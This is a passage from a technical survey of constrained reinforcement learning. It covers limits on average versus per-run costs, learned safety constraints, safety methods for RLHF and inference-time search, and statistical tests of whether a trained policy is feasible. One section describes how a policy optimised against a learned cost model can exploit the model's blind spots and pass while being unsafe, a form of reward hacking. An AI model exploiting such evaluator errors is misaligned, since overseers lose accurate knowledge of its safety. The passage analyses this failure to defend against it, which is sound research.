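| Choose a room and stay | −0.1 | 0.4 | all |
| Fresh coin at each step | −0.1 | 0.15 | half |
| Alternate | −0.1 | −0.1 | none |

All three policies satisfy the limit on average visits, but the staying agent breaks it in every run. Since $g$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives $E^\pi[g(d_\tau)] \ge g(E^\pi[d_\tau])$. A policy that meets a limit on the average single-run score therefore meets the same limit on average visits, but the converse can fail. The stricter constraint still applies only on average, so a designer who needs every run to comply must require $g(d_\tau) \le 0$ almost surely.

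If a single linear limit holds for the average of many runs, at least one run must satisfy it, because an average cannot be lower than every value in it. For example, if only the left room has a 60% limit, half of the staying agent's runs comply. Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the number of runs makes no difference, which is true only because their limit applies to expected visits. In work from the late 1980s cited by Santos and colleagues, Ross and Varadarajan instead required each run's long-run average cost to stay below a threshold with probability one.

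### What the primal-dual guarantees cover

Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study the problem

$$\max_\pi f(d^\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(d^\pi) \le 0,$$

where $f$ is concave, $g$ is convex, and $d^\pi$ is the average discounted share of time spent on each state and action. They prove that there is no duality gap if some policy satisfies the constraint strictly and the policy class can represent, at least in the limit, every possible set of average visits. Their algorithm is a primal-dual method.

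Under further smoothness conditions, the bounds on the loss of reward and the constraint violation fall as $T^{-1/3}$ after $T$ updates, so halving them takes eight times as many updates. If $f$ is strongly concave, the bounds fall as $T^{-1/2}$, and halving them takes four times as many. A variant that tightens the constraint slightly during training achieves zero violation at the same rates.

All of these guarantees concern $g(E^\pi[d_\tau])$, so the agent that stays in one room and breaks the 60% limit in every run would still have "zero violation". The algorithm does not correct this because each gradient step uses only the average visits. The step can treat the derivative of $f(d) - \lambda g(d)$ at the current average as an ordinary reward, which for entropy alone is $-\ln d^\pi(s)$ plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, if the agent spends 90% of its time in the left room on average,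 a visit there earns 0.105 and a visit to the right room earns 2.303. Once the average is even, a visit to either room earns 0.693, whether or not the agent has already been there in the current run, so staying in one room and alternating between them earn the same total.

Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, use the same local reward for objectives that need not be concave, where an algorithm may find only a local optimum. In their example, two policies on a five-by-five grid must behave differently from each other, while their visits stay within a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.1 bits from those of an initial policy. This limit also applies to expected visits, so it does not keep each run close to the initial policy.

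To constrain single runs, a designer can use $F(\tau) = f(d_\tau)$ and $G(\tau) = g(d_\tau)$ in the training loop from the previous section, with the visit counts as memory. The duality result for history-dependent policies then applies to $E^\pi[G(\tau)] \le 0$. Replacing $G$ with an indicator of $g(d_\tau) > 0$ limits the share of runs that break the rule. In the two-room example, a 10% limit on that share would rule out both the staying agent and the one that flips a coin at each step.

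## Learning the objective or constraint from judged trajectories

Every method so far computes $F(\tau)$ and $G(\tau)$ for finished runs, but nobody can write a formula for some requirements, such as considerate driving. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, describe a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. The time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but the same detour may be fine at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Instead of writing a formula, the designer can train a model on people's judgements of recorded runs, which may be labels for single runs or comparisons between two.

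### Labels and comparisons

Suppose judges label each recorded run $\tau_i$ with $\psi_i = 1$ if it is acceptable and $\psi_i = 0$ if it is not. A model with parameters $\phi$ predicts the probability $p_\phi(\tau)$ that a run is acceptable. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the labels,

$$\sum_i \big[\psi_i \log p_\phi(\tau_i) + (1-\psi_i)\log(1 - p_\phi(\tau_i))\big].$$

If the model gives a run a 0.9 probability of being acceptable, an "acceptable" label adds $-0.1$ to this sum and an "unacceptable" label adds $-2.3$. When judges disagree about similar runs, the prediction that maximizes the sum is the share of judges who accept them. The average of $p_\phi$ over a policy's runs therefore estimates how often a judge would accept a run, and the requirement becomes a chance constraint, $E^\pi[p_\phi(\tau)] \ge 1 - \delta$.

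For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run a score $r(\tau)$ and assumes that

$$P(\tau^+ \text{ preferred to } \tau^-) = \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

A run that scores 2 points higher than another wins 88% of comparisons. Training maximises the sum of $\log \sigma(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-))$ over the recorded pairs. To learn a cost, the designer asks which run is more harmful and replaces $r$ with a cost $c$.

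Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which doesn't matter for an objective because the same policy is still best. But a limit on cost requires a fixed zero point, and comparisons alone cannot show whether both runs in a pair are acceptable or neither is, so the designer also needs some absolute labels.

### A safety model with memory

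Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, learn a constraint from safe and unsafe labels. They count a run as unsafe if any segment of it is unsafe, so later good behaviour cannot repair a violation. Their safety model is a recurrent network, like the learned memories described earlier. At each step it reads the state, the action and its memory $h_t$, and outputs a probability $p_t$ that the step is safe. The probability for the whole run is the product:

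$$p_\phi(\tau) = \prod_t p_t(s_t, h_t, a_t), \qquad \log p_\phi(\tau) = \sum_t \log p_t(s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

One step with a low probability is enough to mark the run as unsafe. The logarithm is a sum of per-step terms on the enlarged state $(s_t, h_t)$, so an ordinary critic can learn it.

Their algorithm, SafeSAC-H, extends soft actor-critic. One critic, $Q_R$, estimates future reward, and another, $Q_\psi$, estimates the future sum of $\log p_t$. The policy sees the memory as well as the state and maximises the average of

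$$Q_R(s, h, a) + \lambda\, Q_\psi(s, h, a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s, h),$$

where the last term rewards randomness. The multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts during training, as in the primal-dual loop.

The chance constraint limits the average of a product, which is awkward to split over steps. Low and Kumar therefore use Jensen's inequality, $\log E[p_\phi] \ge E[\log p_\phi]$, and impose the stricter condition

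$$E^\pi\Big[\sum_t -\log p_t\Big] \le -\log(1 - \delta).$$

For a 90% target, the right side is 0.105. A run that the model gives a 0.001 probability of being safe has a charge of 6.9, so at most about 1.5% of runs can be of this kind, even if all the others have no charge. The 90% target then requires more than 98% of runs to be safe. The condition becomes stricter as the model becomes more confident that unsafe runs are unsafe, and if the model gave them zero probability of being safe, the condition would permit none.

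Low and Kumar tested SafeSAC-H on nine control tasks with rules that depend on a window of past steps. A simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold. In the circling tasks, a ball or car was allowed to spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, they collected about 400,000 runs from an agent trained without constraints and labelled them with a script. The safety model classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly.

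They then tested the trained policies against the true rules, with 100 test runs for each of ten random seeds and a target of 90% compliance. They report that SafeSAC-H converged to safe policies, while unconstrained SAC got more reward but quickly settled on unsafe behaviour. A version whose policy and critics did not receive $h_t$ as input did worse on Walker, Hopper and Car-Circle, but reasonably well on most of the other tasks. The current state may contain enough information about recent steps to help, since a car far outside the zone has probably been outside for several steps.

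Another version adjusted $\lambda$ using the original chance constraint instead of the stricter one, and it missed the target in every task. Low and Kumar conclude that this version set $\lambda$ too low. The stricter condition may also have helped by leaving a margin for the safety model's mistakes.

### TraCeS and the probability of no violation so far

TraCeS also predicts whether a run is acceptable, but its per-step numbers have a different definition. Let $P_t$ be the predicted probability that no violation has occurred by step $t$. The credit for step $t$ is the ratio $P_t / P_{t-1}$, with $P_{-1} = 1$, and the product of the ratios telescopes to the probability for the whole run:

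$$p_\phi(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose the probabilities after each of four steps are 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.39. The charges, $-\log(P_t/P_{t-1})$, are about 0.01, 0.01, 0.90 and 0.03, so the third step receives nearly all of the total. A late step in a run that has already failed receives little charge unless it adds new evidence of a violation.

The network keeps each ratio between 0 and 1, so the predicted probability cannot rise as the run continues. This suits permanent violations but not the earlier battery example, in which a charge that is too low at noon may be acceptable by evening.

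A judge can also label a run at checkpoints. If the run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the first violation occurred between steps 21 and 40. TraCeS turns the charges into an ordinary limit on average cost by the same use of Jensen's inequality, then trains the policy with PPO and a multiplier. The policy and the cost critic both take the network's memory as input. As the policy changes, TraCeS selects new runs for labelling whose estimated total charge is most uncertain relative to its size, and retrains the network on old and new labels together.

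Low and colleagues prove that the gap between $\log E[p_\phi]$ and $E[\log p_\phi]$ is at most the variance of $p_\phi$ divided by $2\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest probability the network can give a run. The variance need not shrink with training, although they expect the gap to shrink as the estimates settle. If 10% of a policy's runs are clearly unsafe and the rest clearly safe, an accurate network gives a variance of about 0.09 however long it trains. With 1,000 steps and a cap of 7 on each step's charge, $\epsilon$ can be as small as $e^{-7000}$, so the bound is useless in practice. Low and colleagues point out that the looseness does not make the constraint less safe, because the stricter condition still implies the original one.

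TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated tasks in which acceptable runs had a total cost of at most 25. It was not given the costs or the limit, but its average cost was below 25 in every task, ranging from 11.3 to 24.7. A simpler baseline, built for comparison, learns a cost for each state and action along with a threshold. Its average cost exceeded 25 in seven tasks and reached 284 in Hopper, where a one-legged robot must move forward below a speed limit. TraCeS usually earned less reward than PPO with the true costs. In HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, it earned 2,373 compared with PPO's 3,008.

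These averages do not show whether the method met its aim of making 90% of runs acceptable. An average cost of 24.5 could come from runs that nearly all have costs just below the limit, or from equal numbers of runs with costs of 10 and 39.

The results also depend on the labels. Most experiments used a checkpoint every 5 or 20 steps and a network already trained on other labelled data.

| Change to the labels | Task | Average cost before | Average cost after |
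|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of labels wrong | Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 |
| 20% of labels wrong | Hopper | 18.0 | 49.0 |
| Runs chosen for labelling at random | Hopper | 18.0 | 31.1 |
| Runs chosen for labelling at random | BallRun | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| One label at the end of each run | HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 50.8 |

The "before" figures come from 1,000 labelled runs per policy. The last row used 5,000, so losing the checkpoints did more harm than the extra runs could offset. These changes did less harm on other tasks. The Ant robot, for example, stayed below 25 in all the corresponding tests.

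In one small experiment, a human judge labelled 100 HalfCheetah runs for each of three seeds by whether the cheetah fell within 150 steps. The judge then reviewed ten new runs per seed from each method without knowing which method had produced them. The cheetah stayed upright in 67% of the runs from TraCeS, 50% of those from a method that assumes a known threshold, and 33% of those from the simpler baseline. With 30 runs per method, the estimates are rough, but 67% is well short of TraCeS's usual 90% target.

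### Learning from demonstrations instead

Inverse constraint learning uses recordings of experts who obey the constraint to infer a constraint that would explain why they passed up rewards. If a courier always drives around a park even though the road through it is faster, a ban on that road is a plausible explanation.

If the road through the park were slower, the demonstrations would not show whether it was banned, because the courier would avoid it anyway. Demonstrations of several tasks can help, since the forbidden road is likely to be attractive in at least one of them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) alternates between proposing a constraint and training a policy under it. It gives conditions under which the learned constraint also guarantees safety on new tasks, but the analysis ignores errors from having a limited number of demonstrations.

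Low and Kumar prefer labels to demonstrations because people can often recognise unsafe behaviour in tasks that they could not perform themselves. They also object that methods based on demonstrations usually score each state and action separately, which rules out constraints that depend on the past. Labelled data includes unsafe runs as well, whereas demonstrations show only what experts did and leave the algorithm to infer the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

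### Responses as trajectories

Language models are now the main application of learned objectives and constraints. A model answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$, a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the state is the prompt together with the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment simply adds it to the text:

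$$s_t = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_t).$$

This state contains the full history, so any score for a finished response is a function of the last state, and a designer can give that score as a single reward at the end without adding memory. A policy that uses only the state has the same information as a history-dependent policy, so the duality gap for memoryless agents does not arise. A particular network may still be unable to represent the best policy.

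Credit assignment remains a problem, because a single score for 500 tokens doesn't show which of them made the response harmful. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that training traditionally treats the whole response as one action. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of all the response's tokens together. Over many responses to many prompts, the effects of irrelevant tokens tend to cancel out.

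A designer must also decide what the limit applies to. Each prompt starts a new run, so a limit on average cost applies to the average across users as well as across the responses one user might receive.

### From average cost to every response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to score well on it. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which asks separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. It trains a reward model $r$ on the first set of comparisons and a cost model $c$ on the second. The language model then solves

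$$\max_\pi\; E_{x,y}[r(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{x,y}[c(x, y)] \le 0,$$

with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Safe RLHF uses PPO and adjusts a multiplier on the cost during training, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt don't determine where zero cost lies, because the data would fit equally well if both responses' costs were shifted by the same amount, and that amount could differ for each prompt. According to Chittepu and colleagues, Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms from their own method, so whether the average cost over many prompts meets the limit of zero depends partly on arbitrary shifts in the network's scores.

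Even with a well-placed zero, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Suppose half of all prompts are ordinary and every response to them costs $-4$. The other half are risky, and responses to them cost 6 if harmful and $-2$ if harmless. If a share $h$ of the responses to risky prompts are harmful, the average cost is

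$$\tfrac12(-4) + \tfrac12\big(6h - 2(1-h)\big) = 4h - 3.$$

The limit holds for any $h$ up to 75%. A separate limit for each prompt, $E_y[c(x,y)] \le 0$ for every $x$, prevents ordinary prompts from offsetting risky ones and lowers the maximum to 25%. But harmless answers to a risky prompt can still offset harmful answers to the same prompt, which does not help the user who receives a harmful one. Separate limits are also harder to enforce, because each prompt needs its own multiplier and a deployed model constantly receives new prompts.

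The strictest limit requires $c(x, y) \le 0$ for every response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this condition as hard to solve with neural networks and limits the average cost instead. The rectified method handles it with one multiplier by requiring

$$E_{x,y}\big[\max\{c(x, y), 0\}\big] = 0.$$

This is the expected excess from earlier sections, so a model that brings it to exactly zero meets the limit in every response it can produce. In the paper's experiments, the rectified method produced safer models than Safe RLHF, whose models were not safe enough.

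Chittepu and colleagues keep the limit on the average but ask for evidence that the trained model meets it. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It then trains on the rest with a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average:

$$\hat E[c] + K\, \hat S[c] \le d.$$

The multiple $K$ is larger when the training batches or the set of test prompts are small. Finally, the method generates responses to the reserved test prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on their average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most a chosen $\delta$, if the sample average is approximately normal and prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

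They tested the method on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials on the smallest, with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit on a large set of other prompts. They also ran one trial at each of five limits on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest, $-9$ and $-12$. The cost model still rated 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful, which is possible because the limit applies only to the average.

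*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. It aims for a trained model that is no more likely than a reference model to exceed any cost level $u$:

$$P^\pi(c > u) \le P^{\text{ref}}(c > u) \qquad \text{for every } u.$$

This is first-order stochastic dominance. A weighted version gives more weight to the worst responses and controls a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The paper reports less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, especially on unfamiliar types of prompt, with similar helpfulness. But the standard is relative to a reference model, so if that model often gives harmful answers, the trained model can too.

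In the example with ordinary and risky prompts, these limits permit very different policies:

| What the limit requires | Highest share of harmful responses to risky prompts |
|---|---|
| Average cost over all prompts at most 0 | 75% |
| The same, with a 90% confidence test on 4,000 prompts | about 73% |
| Costs no worse than a reference model that is harmful 30% of the time | 30% |
| Average cost for each prompt at most 0 | 25% |
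| Cost of every response at most 0 | 0% |

The confidence test barely changes the result. It guards against an unlucky sample, not against a limit that permits too much.

### Enforcing a limit while the model writes

Some methods leave the language model's weights unchanged and choose among continuations as it writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost to this stage. Ji and colleagues designed InferenceGuard to keep the cost within a limit with probability one.

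InferenceGuard adds the remaining safety budget to the state, as Sauté RL does for robots, and subtracts each token's nonnegative cost from that budget. A response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this penalised problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite.

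The practical method approximates that best policy by search. It repeatedly samples several blocks of tokens to continue the text and keeps the most promising. A small critic network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. The search gives a large penalty to continuations that the critic predicts will go over the budget. If every continuation fails, the search avoids the tokens it has already tried at those positions.

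Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with other search methods on a standard set of prompts about harmful topics. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and all of them with Beaver-7B, which had already received it. Baselines that subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost often had a reasonable average cost, but many of their individual responses went over the budget. One baseline kept its costs down by writing very short answers, which is easy to do when costs accumulate with each token.

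The theorem concerns the exact solution, so it is consistent with 9% of Alpaca responses exceeding the budget. The search can only choose among continuations that the model produces, and its critic can be wrong. Even the 100% result means only that every response was within the budget according to the cost model, which the search had also used to choose those responses.

### When the learned constraint is wrong

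A policy can satisfy a learned constraint and violate the true one. For any policy,

$$P^\pi(\text{unsafe}) \le P^\pi(\text{rejected}) + P^\pi(\text{unsafe but accepted}),$$

where "rejected" and "accepted" are the learned model's verdicts. Training reduces the first term. It cannot measure the second, and the pursuit of reward may increase it.

Suppose 1% of the labelled van deliveries use a gravel shortcut that always causes excess wear, and the learned model wrongly accepts all of them but classifies every other delivery correctly. The model is then 99% accurate. But if the shortcut also earns more than any other route, the best policy under the learned constraint takes it every time, so the predicted violation rate is zero and the true rate is 100%. The model's accuracy on the labelled data is almost no guide to its accuracy on this policy's deliveries, because the policy always takes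 a route that was rare in that data.

The number that matters is therefore the miss rate $q$, the share of unsafe runs that the model accepts, measured on the trained policy's own runs. If the model rejects a share $\hat\delta$ of those runs, then

$$P^\pi(\text{unsafe}) \le \frac{\hat\delta}{1 - q}.$$

With $\hat\delta = 5\%$ and $q = 60\%$, up to 12.5% of runs may be unsafe. If the model misses every unsafe run, it provides no bound. False alarms do less damage because they do not make an unsafe policy look safe, though they reduce reward and can make a feasible problem look infeasible.

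In Hopper, the simple TraCeS baseline trained its policy to meet a limit learned from labels, but the policy's average true cost was more than 11 times the real limit. Low and colleagues suggest that the labels were not enough to determine the learned cost and limit. The baseline predicts acceptability from the learned limit minus the total learned cost, so adding the same amount to both does not change the prediction, and many combinations of cost and limit fit the labels equally well. The policy may also have exceeded the learned limit, and the published averages are not enough to tell these causes apart.

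For language models, there is less evidence about the true constraint because nobody has an exact rule to test against. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee concerns the average output of the learned cost model, so it would hold even if that model scored every harmful response as safe. They also used GPT-4 to compare HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's responses to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. This suggests that the improvement is not merely an artefact of the cost model, but the comparison does not show how many responses were harmful, and GPT-4 may make some of the same errors as the cost model.

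### Reducing the errors

The most direct remedy is to label runs of the current policy and retrain the model, as TraCeS does throughout training. If the van driver starts using the gravel shortcut, judges see it and the retrained model can reject it. Uncertain runs are informative, and selecting them for labelling lowered the average cost in Hopper from 31.1 to 18.0. But a model can confidently accept an unsafe run, which selection by uncertainty may then miss. A designer can guard against this by also labelling some runs at random, including runs that the model confidently accepts.

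Another approach keeps the policy close to the model's training data. Suppose 0.1% of the reference language model's responses are harmful but missed by the cost model. If a system draws 16 responses and returns the one with the best score, no response can become more than 16 times as likely, so at most 1.6% of the returned responses are of this kind. Choosing block by block, as InferenceGuard does, gives a weaker guarantee because the probability of such a response can grow again at each block.

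RLHF methods usually limit the average KL divergence from the reference model, which constrains rare mistakes only weakly. Even a divergence of 1, measured with natural logarithms, lets responses that make up 0.1% of the reference model's output grow to about 22% of the trained model's. Limiting the divergence therefore slows the exploitation of errors in the cost model but doesn't prevent it.

A safety margin helps with small errors. If the learned cost is never more than 2 units too low, lowering the limit by 2 ensures that the policy meets the true limit. No margin fixes the shortcut example, where the learned model does not detect the problem. The designer has to find that error by judging the trained policy's behaviour without relying on the model used to train it.

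## Testing whether a trained policy is feasible

To test a policy, a designer freezes it, runs it from new starting states and scores each run against the true constraint. A limited number of runs always leaves some doubt about how the policy behaves in general, and the amount of doubt depends on the kind of constraint.

### Counting violations

Suppose a policy breaks a limit in a fraction $p$ of its runs. If the test runs are independent, the probability that $n$ of them contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. For a violation rate of 1%,

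$$0.99^{298} \approx 0.05004, \qquad 0.99^{299} \approx 0.04954.$$

A policy that breaks the limit in 1% of its runs or more therefore produces 299 clean runs less than 5% of the time. So 299 clean runs support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. In general, $n$ clean runs support a rate below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is about $3/n$. A test that tolerates a few violations needs more runs:

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no violations | With at most one | With at most two |
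|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Feasible policies often fail such tests. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 299 runs without a violation. The van driver who earns 5.4 by using the whole 10% allowance passes any valid 95% test at most 5% of the time, so a designer who needs a certificate has to train for a stricter limit. A driver with a 1% violation rate passes the 29-run test about 75% of the time, but earns only 5.04. With 1,000 runs, the test allows up to 84 violations. A driver with a 7.5% rate then passes about 87% of the time and earns 5.3, so the designer gives up less reward with a longer test.

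If a learned model scores the runs, the bound applies only to those scores, so the designer must also account for unsafe runs that the model misses.

### Average costs and tails

For an expectation constraint, the test estimates a mean. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 40, the 95% margin of error after 1,000 runs is

$$1.96 \times \frac{40}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 2.5.$$

With a margin of 2.5, a measured average of 24 is compatible with a true average from 21.5 to 26.5, so it does not show that the policy meets a limit of 25. Reducing the margin to 1 takes about 6,150 runs.

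This calculation assumes that high-cost runs appear in the sample in about their true proportion. Suppose a policy costs 20 in almost every run but 20,000 in one run out of 2,000. Its true average is about 30, but 1,000 test runs have a 61% chance of including no high-cost run, in which case the sample average is 20 with no variation. If the designer knows that no run can cost more than 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for any distribution of costs. With 1,000 runs, that margin is about 39, which is too wide to test a limit of 25.

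Estimates of the tail are even noisier. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of the CVaR of the worst 10% depends mainly on the worst 100. Tangri and Calliess show that if the true violation rate is $p$, the relative variance of its estimate from $N$ runs (the variance divided by $p^2$) scales as $1/(pN)$. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 22% of the true rate when that rate is 2%, and about 100% when it is 0.1%.

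The mean and variance of the cost are easier to estimate when most runs have some cost, but a normal curve fitted to them can greatly underestimate the violation rate. In EcoAnt, a simulated walking task with a limited battery, Tangri and Calliess found that the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, about one run in a billion would violate the limit at that distance, but the trained policies violated it in about one run in 500. Cantelli's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate.

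### Proofs and runtime filters

A single violation proves that a policy is infeasible under an almost-sure constraint, but no number of runs without a violation can prove that it is feasible. A policy that violates the constraint once in a million runs passes a 1,000-run test 99.9% of the time. Even a million runs without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about three in a million.

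Formal verification examines a model of the system instead of sampling from it. The van driver who reads the gauge can produce only three sequences of wear: 0 then 0, 0 then 2, and 2 then 0. None totals more than 2, so the policy is certain to satisfy the limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as the general version of this method. A model checker covers every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms the requirement or returns a run that breaks it. It can do this without listing every run, by tracking which pairs of state and memory are reachable, such as the 400 pairs for the rule about visiting A before B.

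Neural-network policies with continuous inputs are much harder to analyse. Falsification is a weaker method that only searches for a violating run. It can find rare failures that random testing would miss, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the policy is feasible. Even a complete proof applies only to the model, so the proof about the van does not cover real driving if it can cause wear of 3 in one step.

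A runtime filter checks each action before the vehicle or robot carries it out, so the designer does not have to analyse the policy. In the van, a simple device could read the gauge and replace "fast" with "slow" whenever wear has reached 2. The van then stays within the limit under any policy, and the designer has to verify only the device, the gauge and the model of wear. The filter must act early enough that a safe action still exists. It also changes the agent's behaviour, so the designer should measure reward and cost with the filter on.

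### Choosing among checkpoints and seeds

The 299-run test assumes a single policy, chosen before the test. But training usually produces many policies, because designers save copies during each run (checkpoints) and repeat the training with several random seeds. If the designer tests all of these policies and keeps the one with the best result, luck influences the choice.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 1%, and the designer tests each on its own 299 runs. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean test, so the chance that at least one passes is

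$$1 - (1 - 0.0495)^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The same problem affects averages. If all 20 policies have a true mean cost of 26 with a standard deviation of 40, and the designer runs each 100 times, the lowest of the 20 measured averages will be about 18.5.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error among the tests. With 20 checkpoints, each test may pass a bad policy with probability $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which requires

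$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.99} \approx 596.1,$$

or 597 clean runs for each checkpoint. For mean costs with 1,000 runs each, the measured average must be below 21.4 instead of 22.9 to support a limit of 25. The correction works even if the designer tests all the checkpoints on the same starting states, because it does not require the tests to be independent.

Testing only the chosen checkpoint usually takes fewer runs. The designer can compare the 20 checkpoints on 100 runs each, choose one by any rule, and then test it on 299 new runs. That takes 2,299 runs in total, compared with 11,940 for the Bonferroni version. The test needs no correction because the new runs did not influence the choice.

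Extending a failed test is also a form of selection. If a designer sees one violation in 299 runs and continues to 473 to try to meet the one-violation standard, a policy with a 1% violation rate gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Choosing settings after training raises the same problem. Moghimi and Ávila Pires selected among four budgets for their agent in the velocity tasks. A Bonferroni correction for four choices would lower the significance level of each test from 5% to 1.25%.

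### Algorithms that may return no solution

Some learning algorithms include the test and return only policies that pass it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a family called Seldonian algorithms, which may return "No Solution Found" when the data cannot support the required guarantee. In many applications, people can then keep using a working system they already have. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the guarantee, so a useful one must return a solution reasonably often.

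HC-RLHF, the language-model method of Chittepu and colleagues, belongs to this family. Its test uses prompts reserved before training, so it is valid for the same reason as testing a winning checkpoint on new runs. But if the candidate fails and the designer trains another, the old test data has influenced the decision to do so.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an infeasible policy, but the share of returned policies that are infeasible can be much higher. Suppose 1,000 teams each train a policy and apply the 299-run test. For 900 of the policies, the true violation rate is just over the 1% limit, and for the other 100 it is 0.1%. About 45 of the infeasible policies and 74 of the feasible ones pass, so 38% of the policies that pass are infeasible. The share is this high, even though the guarantee holds, because most of the policies tested were infeasible.

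*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) alternates between training and testing a policy until it passes or the computing budget runs out. The test draws random scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The policy fails a scenario if it breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated minimum reward. The algorithm adds failed scenarios to the training set, improves the policy, and tests it again on new scenarios. Passing the test gives 99% confidence that the policy would fail at most 1% of scenarios.

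Their proof applies the guarantee for a single test to whichever candidate finally passes, without correcting for earlier attempts. A designer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can allow the $k$-th test an error probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, because these sum to at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$ and a 1% violation limit, the first candidate then needs 368 runs without a violation and the tenth needs 766. The omission may matter little in practice, because Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 consecutive successful scenarios for each result, and a policy with a 1% failure rate would manage 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts.

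They also tested 25 published policies for simulated walking robots. Earlier researchers had trained these policies with a bonus for staying upright or otherwise healthy, and 19 of them failed the safety test. Some of the 19 may still have had failure rates of 1% or less, since a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs would often fail the test too. Their own method found policies that passed for every task, but it needed far more computation. For the humanoid robot, it took an estimated 10,911 hours of processor time, or 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card for several standard algorithms.

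The certificate supports only the claim that the humanoid fails in at most 1% of scenarios, which is weaker than Curcio and colleagues' claim that it never falls, whatever its starting state. The method's "formal verification" is a statistical test, not a proof about every possible run.

### How benchmarks score agents

Most published comparisons use much less demanding criteria. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), agents incur costs for entering hazardous areas, touching fragile vases, hitting pillars or moving too fast, depending on the task. In one robotic-hand task, each step with a finger joint outside its permitted range incurs a cost of 1. The benchmark adds up the costs over each episode (one run of the task) and averages the totals over ten evaluation rounds and several seeds. An algorithm complies with the limit if this average is at most 25.

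Adding the costs treats different kinds of harm as interchangeable. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that in one navigation task, the single cost combines hazards, contact with vases and how fast the vases move. An agent can therefore satisfy the constraint by avoiding hazards while knocking over more vases.

The number of runs is also small for such a sharp threshold. If each evaluation round is one run, three seeds give 30 runs. With a standard deviation of 40, the margin of error is about 14, before allowing for differences between seeds. In the benchmark's table, Ji and colleagues count an average cost of 23.93 as compliant in one velocity task and 25.23 as a violation in another, but 30 such runs could not reliably show which side of the limit either policy is on. They also write that all the safe algorithms met the limit in the velocity tasks, although the same table lists an average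 cost of 59.85 for one of them with the humanoid.

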